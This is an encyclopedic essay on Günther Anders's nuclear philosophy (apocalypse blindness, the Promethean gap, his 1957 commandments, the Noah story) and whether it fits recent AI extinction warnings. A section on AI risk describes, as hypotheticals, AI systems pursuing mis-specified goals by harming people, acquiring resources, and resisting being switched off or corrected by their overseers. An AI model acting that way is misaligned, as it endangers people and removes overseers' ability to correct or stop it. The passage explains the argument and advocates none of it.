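# Günther Anders's "apocalypse blindness" and warnings of human extinction from AI

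## Günther Anders, the bomb and the AI comparison

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher of technology and a campaigner against nuclear weapons. In a 1956 essay on the hydrogen bomb, he argued that people had become able to end the human race but could not imagine, feel or fear what they could now do. He called this apocalypse blindness and traced it to the Promethean gap, the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel and take responsibility for. Since 2023, many leading AI researchers and the heads of several companies that build the most capable systems have warned that AI could also cause human extinction. Some of Anders's readers now apply his account of the bomb to those warnings, but whether it fits them is disputed.

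### Life and the turn to the bomb

Anders was born Günther Stern in Breslau, then in Germany and now Wrocław, Poland. His father was the psychologist William Stern, now remembered mainly for the intelligence quotient, who also tried to defend the idea of the person against a psychology that reduced people to things. Anders dedicated his main book to his father. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, describes the book as a defense of human dignity against kinds of dehumanization that his father's generation had neither experienced nor expected.

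Günther Anders studied philosophy with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the close description of experience as people have it), and Husserl's most famous pupil, Martin Heidegger. Husserl supervised his dissertation, which Anders defended at Freiburg in 1923, according to *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. He worked as a journalist in Berlin, married the philosopher Hannah Arendt in 1929, and around 1930 began to sign his work "Anders", which is German for "different".

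After the Reichstag fire of February 1933 he fled to Paris, and three years later he went on to the United States. He found few chances to publish there. Pollmann (2024), in *The Second Death*, notes that he lived mainly on odd jobs, on assembly lines and in the Hollywood film studios. The jobs fed his philosophy. He drew on his own failures at the assembly line when he described a worker who cannot keep up with a machine and is ashamed of it, and a diary entry from California in 1942 records a companion at a technology museum who hid his hands behind his back in front of the exhibits. Anders named this feeling Promethean shame, the sense of inferiority that people have before the perfection of the things they have made. In 1950 he settled in Vienna, where he stayed for the rest of his life. (Pollmann puts the return to Europe in 1952.)

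Anders learned of the bombing of Hiroshima, which changed the direction of his work, from the radio on 6 August 1945. In a 1982 introduction, which the website Aphelis reproduces in French translation, he recalled that the news left him in a stupor he could not shake off or put into words for years. He first tried to write about it in 1952 or 1953 but, by his own account, managed hardly more than a confession that he could not picture what "we" had produced. A few days later he saw that this inability was itself the danger, because people who cannot picture what they have done are likely to do it again.

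So the theory began as an account of Anders's own failure, which he believed everyone shared. Introspection is a respectable source of philosophical ideas, but it is weak evidence about people in general. Using apocalypse blindness to explain how the public reacts to a danger, nuclear or otherwise, requires more evidence.

Anders also counted the death camps among the great breaks of his life, and he thought they and Hiroshima belonged together, as mass killing that people carried out as technical work. He singled out Hiroshima because he held that the bomb threatened all of humanity. In a passage that Pollmann quotes in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, he wrote that the camps had already made a mockery of the old premise that all humans are mortal, and that since the bomb it is "humanity as a whole that can be killed". Taken literally, this was not yet true in 1945, when two fission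 bombs could destroy two cities but no country had the means to kill mankind. Anders wrote the essay after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and as Dawsey points out, he made the hydrogen bomb central to the argument. For him, Hiroshima was when the possibility entered history, and it proved that a government would use such a weapon.

### The nuclear writings

Anders called what he did "occasional philosophy". He meant thinking that starts from a particular disturbing thing and approaches it in several attempts, each of them provisional. Dries and Walker (2023), in *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, a reassessment of his nuclear essays, take this method seriously and find him more self-critical in those essays than almost anywhere else. It also explains why the works come in such different forms. In order, the main ones are these:

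- 1956: "On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness", the closing essay in the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, gives the full argument. The American magazine Dissent printed part of it that spring as *Reflections on the H Bomb*, where Anders begins from the claim that modern people regard nothing as infinite except their own power, which is now a power to destroy.
- 1957: Anders's *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, a short set of moral instructions in which he tells readers to make "Atom" their first thought on waking, came out in the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in July.
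- 1959: "Theses for the Atomic Age", a separate text despite the similar title, contains his call to fight a man-made apocalypse as what he called "Anti-Apocalyptics", a word that The Brooklyn Rail quotes in an essay on his relevance to climate change.
- 1959–61: Anders exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who took part in the Hiroshima mission and later broke down. Eatherly and Anders (1961), in *Burning Conscience*, collected 71 letters, some of them to or from third parties.
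- 1972: *Endzeit und Zeitenende* ("End Time and the End of Time") brought together essays, manifestos, lectures and a fable on the nuclear situation. The publisher C. H. Beck reissued it in 1981, with a new preface, as *Die atomare Drohung* ("The Atomic Threat").

The 1956 volume is the most important. Its parts look unrelated: essays on Promethean shame, radio and television, Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and the bomb. Anders told his friend Herbert Marcuse that he had cobbled it together. According to Pollmann, he felt compelled to gather the older pieces into a book only after he had finished the essay on the bomb. He later described everything he wrote afterwards as paraphrases of this main work.

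For almost seventy years, English readers had some paraphrases of Anders's argument but very little of the work itself. Dissent printed extracts from two of the essays in 1956. The commandments reached English readers through the Eatherly letters, and the theses through the Massachusetts Review in its 1961/62 volume. The commandments and theses are appeals, in which Anders mostly asserts the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine, then says what to do about it. His long analysis of that gap stayed in German until Christopher John Müller's translation of the first volume, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, came out in 2025 (booksellers' records give 23 December). The second volume had appeared in German in 1980, and Anders never published a planned third. In *Günther Anders Today*, Political Theology Network's symposium on the translation, the editors still describe what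 exists in English as a small fraction of his writing.

The timing has shaped how people read him. The University of Minnesota Press advertises Anders's book as "eerily predictive" of current debates on automation, global warming and artificial intelligence, and the English title encourages that reading. *Antiquiertheit* literally means antiquatedness, and is an old-fashioned word even in German. Pollmann thinks "obsolescence" is a fitting choice because it connects Anders to present fears that machines will make people and their skills redundant, but she also points out that the German title conveys how people fall behind their own products in time. Dawsey thinks Anders speaks to the present but warns readers against taking his relevance for granted. Now that the 1956 essay is in English, readers can check the recent comparisons against what Anders argued about the bomb.

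### What an AI extinction warning claims

An AI extinction warning is a public claim that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people. It usually concerns future systems, particularly superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The usual argument has three steps. The first is that such systems are possible and companies are trying to build them. If the companies succeed, people will share the world with something that can plan, persuade, do science and write software better than people can.

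Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its behavior scores well on some measure, rather than by writing out what it should want. The measure only stands in for what they care about, so a system can learn to score well while aiming at something else, and good behavior in tests does not settle whether it has. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Eisikovits (2023) retells in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, an article that rejects the conclusion. An AI system with the task of making as many paper clips as possible might destroy factories and cause car accidents to get raw materials. Eisikovits also gives a more modest version, in which an AI system whose user wants a table at a popular restaurant shuts down phone networks and traffic lights to keep other diners away.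 Both systems cause harm without malice, because their goals leave out nearly everything people value and they are capable enough to pursue them.

The last step is loss of control. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will generally do better with more resources, and worse if somebody switches it off or changes its goal. A capable planner therefore has a reason to resist correction, and one that is much more capable than its overseers might succeed. In this argument, people die because they are in the way or because the system uses up what they need to live. A skeptic can challenge each step by doubting that superintelligence is near, that training will produce goals so far from the intended ones, or that developers would miss the signs for long enough to lose control. But someone who accepts all three claims has no obvious reason to expect anything less than a very large catastrophe.

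The most prominent warning of this kind contains none of that reasoning. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

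DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organizers explained that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted a succinct statement to open up discussion. Because it is so short, the statement gives no mechanism, probability or date. Somebody could sign it out of fear that a superintelligence will escape control, or that terrorists will use AI to design a virus. The signatures are good evidence that many people who understand the technology took extinction seriously as a possibility, but they reveal little about which argument had convinced them.

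The people warning about AI made the comparison with the bomb themselves. In the press release, the center likened the growing concern to early discussions of atomic energy and quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the conversations "that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". The signed sentence makes a narrower comparison, placing AI beside nuclear war only as a priority. A person can accept that ranking and still think the two dangers work quite differently, or that people fail to grasp them for different reasons.

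Three views of the comparison with Anders are plausible. The first, which Robert Bellafiore suggests in Compact's *Günther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World*, is that the AI warnings repeat Anders's diagnosis, because engineers are again building something whose consequences exceed what anyone can imagine or take responsibility for. The second is that the comparison with the bomb fails, because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities when Anders wrote, while the AI catastrophe is a prediction about systems that nobody has built yet. The third is that the warnings are themselves a symptom of the awe of machines that Anders described, and that people who talk of an all-powerful AI are revering their own product.

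## Why people cannot grasp the end they can cause

In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), Anders accepted that people knew what a nuclear war would lead to, and was puzzled by how little this knowledge affected them. He wrote that he had looked for fear and found less than a flu epidemic would cause. Commentators of the time liked to speak of an "age of anxiety", but Anders dismissed this as a fashion because hardly anyone who talked about anxiety did so out of anxiety. He proposed calling the period the age of the inability to fear.

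Anders admitted that he exaggerated. In the introduction to the book, he defends exaggeration as a method and compares it to a microscope, because some things are invisible at their natural size. In the essay on the bomb, he adds that when everybody plays something down, a writer has to exaggerate it by the same amount. His flat statements about what "we" can and cannot feel are therefore meant to make a pattern visible, not to measure it, and a reader still has to ask how much of the pattern is real.

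### The Promethean gap

*Gefälle*, the German word translated as "gap", means a slope or a drop between two levels. Anders uses it for the growing disparity between human faculties. Making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility each have a capacity beyond which they stop registering any increase. People can plan and carry out the destruction of a city, but they can imagine the result only as a blur of smoke, blood and rubble, and they can feel or answer for even less. Making and thinking can grow almost without limit, imagination much less, and feeling hardly at all, so the gap widens with technical progress even if nobody becomes more callous.

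In the commandments of 1957, Anders writes that action now goes further than imagination. Earlier generations took it for granted that imagination goes further than reality, as it did when people dreamed of flying long before they could. In *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, a Spanish version of the theses he wrote in 1959, Anders (1960) calls people today inverted utopians because they cannot imagine what they produce, whereas ordinary utopians have ideas they are unable to carry out.

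Anders's best-known illustration is a scale of numbers. In the commandments, he writes that a person can at best repent the murder of one man and may be able to imagine ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". The figures vary between texts (in 1956 he speaks of killing thousands, or tens of thousands) and he never says where they come from, but his argument depends only on their order. He concludes that "the more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance". Picturing the victim, and the horror or pity that comes with it, normally stops a person from killing. If the picture and the feeling fail as the numbers rise, there is less to hold a person back from worse deeds.

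Psychologists call a stimulus "subliminal" when it is too small to produce a reaction. In the theses, Anders adds "supraliminal" for one that is too large to produce a reaction or set off any inhibition. He had used the word differently in 1956, when he called nuclear war "historically supraliminal", meaning that it would end history instead of becoming an event in it. Extinction is supraliminal in both senses. A hundred thousand deaths are too many to feel, but they leave survivors who can count and mourn them, while extinction would leave nobody to do so. Anders writes in the theses that it is hard enough to imagine that somebody we love no longer exists, even though the rest of the world is still there. To imagine the end of mankind, we would have to imagine that world gone too.

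Anders considers the objection that this gap is only the familiar difference between abstract thought, which ranges widely, and perception, which is limited to what is nearby. He accepts that the two differences are related but denies that they are the same, since destroying a city is not a feat of abstraction and picturing its destruction is not an act of perception. He also concedes that a gap is not a defect in itself, because faculties serve different purposes and it would probably be a biological disadvantage if they all had the same reach.

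The trouble begins when people's ability to act loses touch with their ability to grasp what they are doing. A reporter asked a bomber pilot who had just returned what he had been thinking about during the flight, and the pilot answered that he couldn't stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. In older moral conflicts, such as duty against inclination, the two sides at least fought over the same thing. Anders sees no conflict here, and that alarms him more than a conflict would. He mentions another pilot, whose case the American press had covered, who tried after the war to take in what he had done, failed, and fled to a monastery. After a year there, the man said, "I still don't get it".

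### Progress, specialists and work

Anders calls the gap the main root of apocalypse blindness because it is part of being human. He then adds causes specific to a particular period. One is that the bomb appeared at the end of a war, just when millions of people could go to bed without fear of the police or an air raid for the first time in years, and they did not want to start being afraid again.

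Faith in progress goes back much further. People who believe that history improves by itself expect no ending, least of all a bad one, and assume that whatever is wrong with the world will soon be put right. Anders thinks this belief shaped people's attitude to time so thoroughly that even Europeans who had given up on progress could not seriously expect an end. (In an endnote he adds that the belief was still flourishing in the United States and the Soviet Union.) He contrasts this with earlier centuries, when a minor event or an omen could set off waves of terror about the end of the world. The revolutionaries of his own century, who promised a classless society or a thousand-year Reich, still expected the kingdom that would follow the end, but no longer a judgment that might also fall on them.

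He finds the same attitude in smaller habits. Americans, he says, make up their dead to look alive and advertise cemeteries like holiday resorts. He adds that people who trust the future to arrive by itself do not look far into it. To a reader in 1956, 1967 was the future, but the people of 2500 were too remote to count as anybody's descendants, although a nuclear war could decide whether they would ever live.

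Division of labor gives people a different reason to ignore the danger. Every problem is assigned to specialists, and this one belongs to politicians and the military. In the commandments, Anders writes that people who are not allowed to meddle in a problem soon feel that they do not need to, and they leave the fear to another department. His example in the theses is Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor. In April 1957, eighteen nuclear physicists publicly opposed the government's plans for tactical nuclear weapons, and Adenauer told them that they were not competent in the matter. Anders replies that there is no such competence. He considers mankind's survival the most public question there has ever been, and he sees no reason to think that the people at the top imagine the danger any better than those below.

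This follows from a more general principle, which Anders states in 1956 as "what I cannot do does not concern me". He means that people stop taking in whatever they have no power over. He thinks many thousands of Germans under Hitler probably knew about the death camps, but doing anything about them was out of the question from the start, so they went on living as if they did not know. On this account, powerlessness leads to blindness, which reverses the usual assumption that people do nothing because they have failed to notice.

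Anders uses the concept of mediality to explain the blindness of the people who run the apparatus, who cannot claim that it is none of their business. Modern work, as he describes it, is neither quite active nor passive. An employee keeps pace with an operation that somebody else designed, sees only one step of it, and is considered conscientious for doing that step well. The purpose is not the employee's concern, and a worker who resigned because the product was immoral would be thought a fool. Anders quotes a proverb from Molussia, a country he invented: dirt divided by a thousand is clean. He expects that if the bomb were used, so many people would have contributed small steps that in the end nobody would have done it.

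Anders developed this idea from the trials for crimes against humanity after the war. Many defendants had seemed hurt, even indignant, that a court should hold them responsible for what they had helped to do. Anders thought they had behaved in the camps much as their workplaces had taught them to, and he did not attribute this to unusual depravity. In his view, an employee of a death camp had not "acted" but worked. He insisted that he was not excusing anyone, and pointed out that only chance had kept him from being one of the victims. But he believed that the style of work that made the crimes possible still existed, in Detroit as much as in Stalingrad, and he saw nothing in it that would prevent them from happening again.

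People who work like this rely on things going on without them. Their work stops when the siren sounds, not when a product is finished, so it gives them no practice in thinking about ends. They are also used to regarding every product as morally neutral, and the idea that one product, the bomb, might be absolutely evil sounds silly to them. In the theses, Anders adds a further stage, in which pressing a button replaces work. The effort of working reminds people that they are doing something, but whoever presses the button feels no effort and is far from the victims.

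The fullest statement of mediality is *Wir Eichmannsöhne* ("We, Sons of Eichmann"), an open letter of 1964 to Klaus Eichmann. His father, Adolf Eichmann, had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and Israel had hanged him two years earlier. In the letter Anders traces the murder of millions to two conditions that had outlasted the Nazi state. One is the Promethean gap, and the other is that the world is turning into a single great machine, in which people are parts and have to worry only about whether they function. Since everyone now lives under these conditions, everyone is in that sense a child of Eichmann's world, and Anders invites the son to break with his father and join the movement against nuclear weapons. The invitation would make no sense if the son were only a part of a machine, so Anders must think that a person can step out of mediality, however rarely.

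### Why the bomb is not a means

The last cause is that people mistake the bomb for a weapon, which is a means to an end. Anders argues that the bomb cannot be a means. A means serves its end and disappears once the end is reached. But even the bomb's smallest effect would be larger than any political or military aim, and would probably leave nobody to pursue further aims. Using the bomb would therefore destroy the end it was supposed to serve. It could be a means only for somebody who wanted to destroy the world, and even that person would have no reason to build more bombs, since Anders thought the existing stock was enough. He imagines an official in charge of increasing the hydrogen bomb's explosive power, who loses his mind when he realizes that the product can still be improved but its effect, the end of the world, cannot.

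Anders thinks that classifying the bomb as a weapon decides which questions people ask about it. They ask how far a weapon reaches, what it costs and when to use it. They do not ask whether it should exist, because in a society organized around producing means, a critic of the purpose looks like a saboteur. In his theses, Anders goes further and calls the term "atomic weapon" itself a lie. He thinks the lie is effective because a single word does not look like an assertion, so nobody thinks of contradicting it. He declines to say what the bomb is instead. He borrows the method of negative theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not, and he maintains that someone under threat does not owe the threatener a definition.

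The argument is strong against all-out war with large arsenals but much weaker against the use of a single bomb. The United States dropped two to make Japan surrender. Japan did surrender, and the American government survived to benefit. Whatever one thinks of the bombings, they did not destroy the end they were meant to serve. Anders could answer that by 1956 nobody could count on a war stopping at one bomb, and that even tests went beyond their purpose. He cites the Japanese fisherman Aikichi Kuboyama, whom he calls the first victim of the hydrogen bomb, and whose death in 1954 could not be called part of an experiment. But this answer depends on how a war would probably go, which strategists can dispute, and does not follow from the concept of a means.

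### Feeling, organization and classification

Anders presents all of this as one diagnosis, but it contains at least three claims that could be true or false independently: that human feeling has a limit, that modern organization keeps people from seeing what they do, and that people have put the bomb in the wrong category. Each claim also predicts blindness in different people. If feeling has a limit, a president should be as blind as a miner, and Anders says he is. If organization is to blame, the blindest should be those who see only one step of the process. If the cause is misclassification, the blindness should appear among people who discuss the bomb tactically.

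Anders's claim about feeling would be hard to defend if people's grief, guilt or fear kept rising with the number of victims, and psychologists have since run experiments on this. His own account also raises a difficulty, because if people before the eighteenth century trembled at the end of the world, human beings can evidently fear the end of everything. He could reply that they feared judgment and hell, torments each of them expected to suffer in person, rather than a future in which nobody exists. This seems right, but it narrows his claim. The limit would then apply to feeling for large numbers of other people and to the thought of nothing at all, but people could still fear a final catastrophe.

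Anders was also unsure whether the limit on what people can feel is fixed. In an appendix to the essay, he argues that feelings have a history, though they change more slowly than ideas or deeds. Nazi propaganda manufactured new feelings on a huge scale, and a Bruckner symphony can expand a listener's feeling well beyond its everyday size. Anders needed feelings to be changeable because he wanted his readers to enlarge their capacity to imagine and feel through deliberate exercise, though he said he did not know whether this was possible. Strictly, then, he could claim only that people have not yet managed to feel the danger, not that they cannot.

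People deep inside the apparatus who saw clearly what they were making would be evidence against the claim about organization, and Anders himself supplies some. He exempts scientists from the general calm, and remarks that apocalyptic fear among the non-religious was new. In an endnote he describes the collaborator troubled by his own work as a figure unknown before the atomic bomb, and names Oppenheimer, who in his reading had scruples even about having scruples. Physicists were specialists, yet they were among the most frightened. The best defense of Anders is that a physicist who designs a bomb knows what the finished thing does, while someone who machines a casing need not, so his theory would predict this exception. But physicists have the same feelings as everyone else. If seeing the whole was enough to alarm them, the limit on what people can feel explains less than Anders thought,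 and the arrangement of work explains more.

Anders's claim that the bomb is wrongly classified as a weapon is a philosophical argument, and one can refute it by finding a goal that would survive the bomb's use. The misclassification looks like the weakest of the three causes of blindness. It may help people stop thinking about the bomb, but correcting it does not enable them to picture what the bomb would do. Anders had corrected it and, by his own account, still could not.

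The distinction also affects who is to blame. Anders knew that a limit all human beings share is a good excuse. He warns against phrases like "the suicide of mankind", and against his own habit of writing "we", because they make everybody slightly guilty and nobody actually guilty. Most people never wanted the bomb, and particular people decide whether to make and use it. Yet he also holds that these people can imagine its effects no better than anyone else. He therefore places the guilt in the present and the future. However innocent people may have been before, they now know what the bomb means, and they become guilty if they do not open the eyes of others. This position works only if the blindness is partial, because people who could not grasp the danger at all could hardly have a duty to point it out.

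### Acting on numbers that nobody feels

Even if there is a limit to what people can feel, they will not necessarily fail to act. A health ministry can order vaccines because of a forecast of deaths, and an engineer can build a safety margin into a bridge, without mourning the people who would otherwise have died. Institutions exist partly so that decisions can take large losses into account without anyone having to feel them. Anders himself campaigned for decades against something he said he could not imagine.

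Anders could reasonably reply that he was mostly explaining why a restraint is missing. The ministry's job is to prevent deaths, so it can act on a forecast without any extra feeling. A nuclear force's job is to be ready to cause deaths, and it can function even if nobody in it feels anything, so something has to stop it. Feeling often stops people from killing in ordinary circumstances. With nuclear weapons, he would say, people have removed that safeguard and have not checked whether there is another.

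Anders also distrusted the calculations, and complained in 1956 that people had built computing machines to take over their responsibility. He called the machines oracles and automatic consciences. Such a machine weighs losses against gains, which it can do only with finite quantities, so it has to treat human survival as a finite item that a large enough gain could outweigh. A forecast of influenza deaths avoids this problem because everyone assumes there will be a population afterwards. Anders also thought that people could use knowledge as an alibi, and that they sometimes cry "I know, I know!" so as not to have to know any more.

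Deterrence is harder for Anders to explain. Governments that had the bomb threatened each other with it for decades without using it, and the obvious explanation is that their leaders understood what would follow. Deterrence is also a problem for his argument that the bomb is not a means, because a threat that nobody carries out can serve an end that survives, which is to keep the other side from attacking.

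In the commandments Anders answers that nobody has ever made a product solely in order not to use it, and that the bomb had already destroyed two cities. In 1956 Anders goes further, saying that the bomb is in constant use as blackmail. Its owner doesn't have to make a threat, and it would be blackmail even if the owner were Saint Francis. Since nobody can confine its effects to an enemy, the owner blackmails his own population too. These points are stronger objections to the morality of deterrence than to the idea that leaders grasped the danger. By calling the bomb blackmail, Anders even concedes that it can serve a purpose as long as it remains a threat.

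Anders could better explain leaders' restraint with his distinction between knowing and grasping. A leader who expects to lose his own capital has reason enough to hold back without picturing the end of mankind. Restraint would then show that leaders knew the consequences, which Anders never denied, but not that they could imagine or feel them. That is a fair reply, but it means that knowledge without feeling can stop a government from using the bomb, at least for a time. It also makes the theory hard to test. If firing the bomb would confirm the blindness and holding back does not count against it, the evidence has to come from something other than the decision, such as what leaders said and planned when they thought about nuclear war.

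## The commandments for the atomic age

Anders thought that people already knew about the bomb and saw little use in telling them again, so his commandments of 1957 prescribe exercises. He addresses a single reader as "you" and begins at the moment of waking, so the text reads like a morning prayer, although Anders was an unbeliever. Costello (2014), in *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*, argues that Anders chose the religious tone deliberately but restrained it to avoid manipulating anyone.

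Anders wants "Atom" to be our first thought of the day because people who wake up in the same bed as yesterday assume the world is stable. Individuals have always been mortal, but since the bomb mankind is "killable" too, and for Anders mankind includes the dead and the unborn. If everyone alive died, nobody would remember earlier generations and there would be no later ones. He imagines a door in front of us inscribed "Nothing will have been". The inscription is literally false, because an event that nobody remembers still happened. But he also writes, more carefully, that the past would be as though it had never been. The dead would plausibly lose something if nobody were left to read them, mourn them or finish what they started.

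The second thought is that the apocalypse is our own work and that we do not know what we are doing. Anders concludes that the central task is to enlarge what he calls moral fantasy, the capacity to imagine and feel the effects of one's actions. Readers who do not want to resign themselves to the Promethean gap, he says, have to stretch their imagination "violently", and their feeling even more, until both match what they do. This is the most important of his rules but also the vaguest, because he gives no method for following it.

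The commandment to widen one's sense of time is more concrete. Anders observes that planned economies in the East already treated the coming decades as products they were making. People in the West made no such plans, but they too were affecting the remotest future, for example by conducting nuclear tests that could damage the health of later generations. Because they know this, he considers it criminal negligence to act as if they did not. In the theses of 1959, he calls our grandchildren neighbors in time and says that if we set fire to our own house, the flames will reach cities that nobody has built yet.

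The next rule is to have the courage to be afraid, and to feel as much fear as the danger warrants. In the theses, Anders calls this fear fearless, because it excludes any fear of people who mock the frightened as cowards. It drives people into the streets rather than under the bed. He also calls it a loving fear, felt for the whole world and future generations as well as for oneself. Anders wants readers to pass it on, too. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his version of the commandment to love one's neighbor: "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself."

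People cannot produce a feeling on command, though, so it is hard to see how feeling enough fear could be a duty. Anders partly accepts this objection. He expects people to fail repeatedly, perhaps without any progress, but he thinks each failure is useful because it makes them wary of starting anything else whose effects they could not fear. Engineers who try and fail to picture what a device would do have learned something about it, and can treat the failure as a reason to stop. On this reading, a person can follow the rule without ever feeling the right amount of fear.

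Anders then argues, as in his reply to Adenauer, that nobody is specially competent to decide about everyone's survival, so all people have the same right and duty to speak. He complains that the supposed experts deny ordinary people even the right to be afraid, on the grounds that conscience presupposes responsibility and responsibility belongs to another department. His argument is convincing about whether to run the risk, but much less so about the facts. In a 1957 radio address that Costello quotes, the chemist Linus Pauling explained that bomb tests had put strontium-90, a new radioactive substance, into everybody's bones. Laypeople needed specialists to find that out.

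Several of the rules concern words. Anders tells readers to refuse to call the bomb a means or a deterrent, for reasons he had mostly given the year before, and to reject cozy names such as "Operation Grandpa", which was given to a hydrogen bomb explosion. He also objects to calling hydrogen bomb tests "experiments". He argues that a real experiment stays inside a laboratory, whereas a hydrogen bomb test is not contained, and its designers are trying to find out how far the blast and fallout can reach. The effects of the tests, including Kuboyama's death, are therefore already part of history, and Anders concludes that governments that say they have yet to decide whether to use the bomb have in effect decided. He also tells readers to "sabotage" any purely tactical discussion of nuclear weapons, even if people laugh at them, and to bring the conversation back to the danger to mankind.

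### Kant's test, applied to things

Anders condenses all this into one commandment, to have and use only things whose inherent maxims could become one's own, and so the maxims of a general law. He models it on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which says to act only on a maxim that you could also want as a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "I will make a false promise whenever it gets me out of trouble". Kant's test is to imagine everybody acting on it. Nobody would then believe promises, so the liar's plan would not work and the maxim fails.

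Anders keeps the test but applies it to instruments. He argues that people now deal with one another through instruments, and that what happens to the person at the other end depends on how the instrument works, whatever its owner intends. A high official in the atomic field who examined his conscience in the traditional way would hardly find anything very evil there. Anders says he should examine his instruments instead, where he would find, on a cosmic scale, the principle of Herostratus, the Greek who burned down the temple at Ephesus to become famous. In the theses, Anders describes the bomb's principle as indifference to what we destroy.

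Since a bomb cannot literally have principles, Anders is best read as saying that some things allow only one way of treating people, and that anyone who keeps such a thing has accepted that treatment in advance. The rule therefore covers owning the bomb as well as using it, and a government that keeps the bomb with good intentions still breaks it.

Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, traces the rule back to Anders's 1956 book, where it applied only to possessions. Grelz also quotes what looks like the opposite rule, to act so that one's maxim could be that of the apparatus one belongs to, and treats it as a broader application of the same idea. This second rule makes more sense as a parody of what workplaces and machines already require of people. Konrad Liessmann, whom Grelz quotes, seems to read Anders this way, since he describes an imperative of technology that in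 practice guides people more strongly than any moral law.

The rule works best for things with a single use, but most things have several. According to Dries and Walker, Anders himself later conceded that basic research in the natural sciences is inherently ambiguous, because people can use its results well or badly, and that stopping all of it on suspicion might prevent the good uses along with the bad.

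### Why disarmament is never final

The commandments end by warning against relief, even if governments stop testing and producing nuclear bombs and destroy the ones they have. Anders says that governments may stop testing only because they already have enough bombs, and it would be uneconomical to make mankind "deader than dead". Even after every bomb was destroyed, people would still "have" the bomb, because they would know how to make it. In an age of mass production, he argues, the blueprint matters more than the single object, and blueprints are as indestructible as Plato's Ideas, the eternal forms that physical things merely copy. Since people can't get rid of the bomb, the only possible goal is never to use it, which takes "daily repeated acts" because they will always be able to.

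If knowing how to build the bomb counts as having it, nobody can obey the commandment Anders has just laid down, to have only things with acceptable maxims. The argument also makes disarmament look less valuable than it is. A country without bombs would need fissile material, factories and trained people to make one, and while it assembled them, others would have time to notice and object. Anders calls this delay hardly more than a respite, but a year between deciding to build a weapon and having it is very different from the few minutes a missile crew needs to launch one.

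For Anders, restraint also has to last forever. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent. At 0.1 percent a year it is about 90 percent, but over thousands of years war becomes nearly certain even at that rate. The yearly risk therefore has to keep falling, and renewing the same restraint every day is not enough. Dismantling weapons is one of the more obvious ways to lower the risk.

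### Noah and the warning meant to prove false

Anders closed the theses by explaining that he had published his words "in order to prevent them from becoming true", and that nothing is more frightful than to be right. He hoped that people would act on his prediction and so make it false.

He expressed this idea in a story about Noah, "Die beweinte Zukunft" ("The Future Mourned"), which Heiser's *The Noah Complex* (2023) dates to 1961. Noah has planned a hundred arks, but nobody believes in the flood, and he tears up the plans. Then he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning his wife or a beloved child may wear, and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah replies that many have, and that they themselves are the dead. They ask when this happened, and he says, "Tomorrow." He explains that the day after tomorrow the flood will be over and nobody will be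 left to mourn, so he has come to reverse time and mourn tomorrow's dead today. He goes home and washes off the ashes. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false", and later a roofer joins them.

The carpenter cannot stop the rain or save the whole city with one ark. He can only disprove the claim that nobody will survive to mourn. The bomb leaves more room for hope than the flood, because people would cause a nuclear war themselves and could prevent it altogether. Heiser compares Noah with climate protesters who glue themselves to roads, and worries that theatrical warnings may mainly let the protesters say afterwards that they tried. Noah escapes this charge because two people with building skills come to him the same evening.

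The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy builds a theory on the story in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. He rejects the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against grave harm, because he thinks uncertainty was never the main obstacle. People can know that a disaster is coming and still not believe it. Dupuy cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. He also cites an English researcher's observation that communities recognize a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist, which is close to Anders's principle that what I cannot do does not concern me.

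People ordinarily picture the future as a tree with many branches. A warning describes the branch they will reach unless they act. If they do act, it remains true that the disaster could have happened, so the warning involves no paradox. Dupuy's example is a radio traffic report that predicts a jam partly so that drivers will avoid the road. But he thinks a disaster on one branch among many never seems quite real. He therefore proposes to regard the future as fixed and to look back at the present from a time after the catastrophe, as Noah does.

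This creates a paradox. If the catastrophe is fixed, nobody can prevent it, and if people do prevent it, the image of the future that moved them was false. Dupuy responds by leaving a small probability, ε, that prevention will fail. He argues that people should agree on an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make them block it, "barring an accident". The possible accident keeps the catastrophe in the future, and because the threat is real, prevention works with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, the catastrophe would no longer be part of the future, and people would have no reason to guard against it.

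Most of this doesn't depend on the metaphysics. Someone who believes in a branching future can also say that people stay careful only while they think something could go wrong. Dupuy adds the psychological claim that people respond better to a disaster they regard as destined than to one they regard as merely possible. He supports it with recollections and literary examples, but the opposite seems about as likely, since people who believe a disaster is destined may give up.

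### Successful warnings and false alarms

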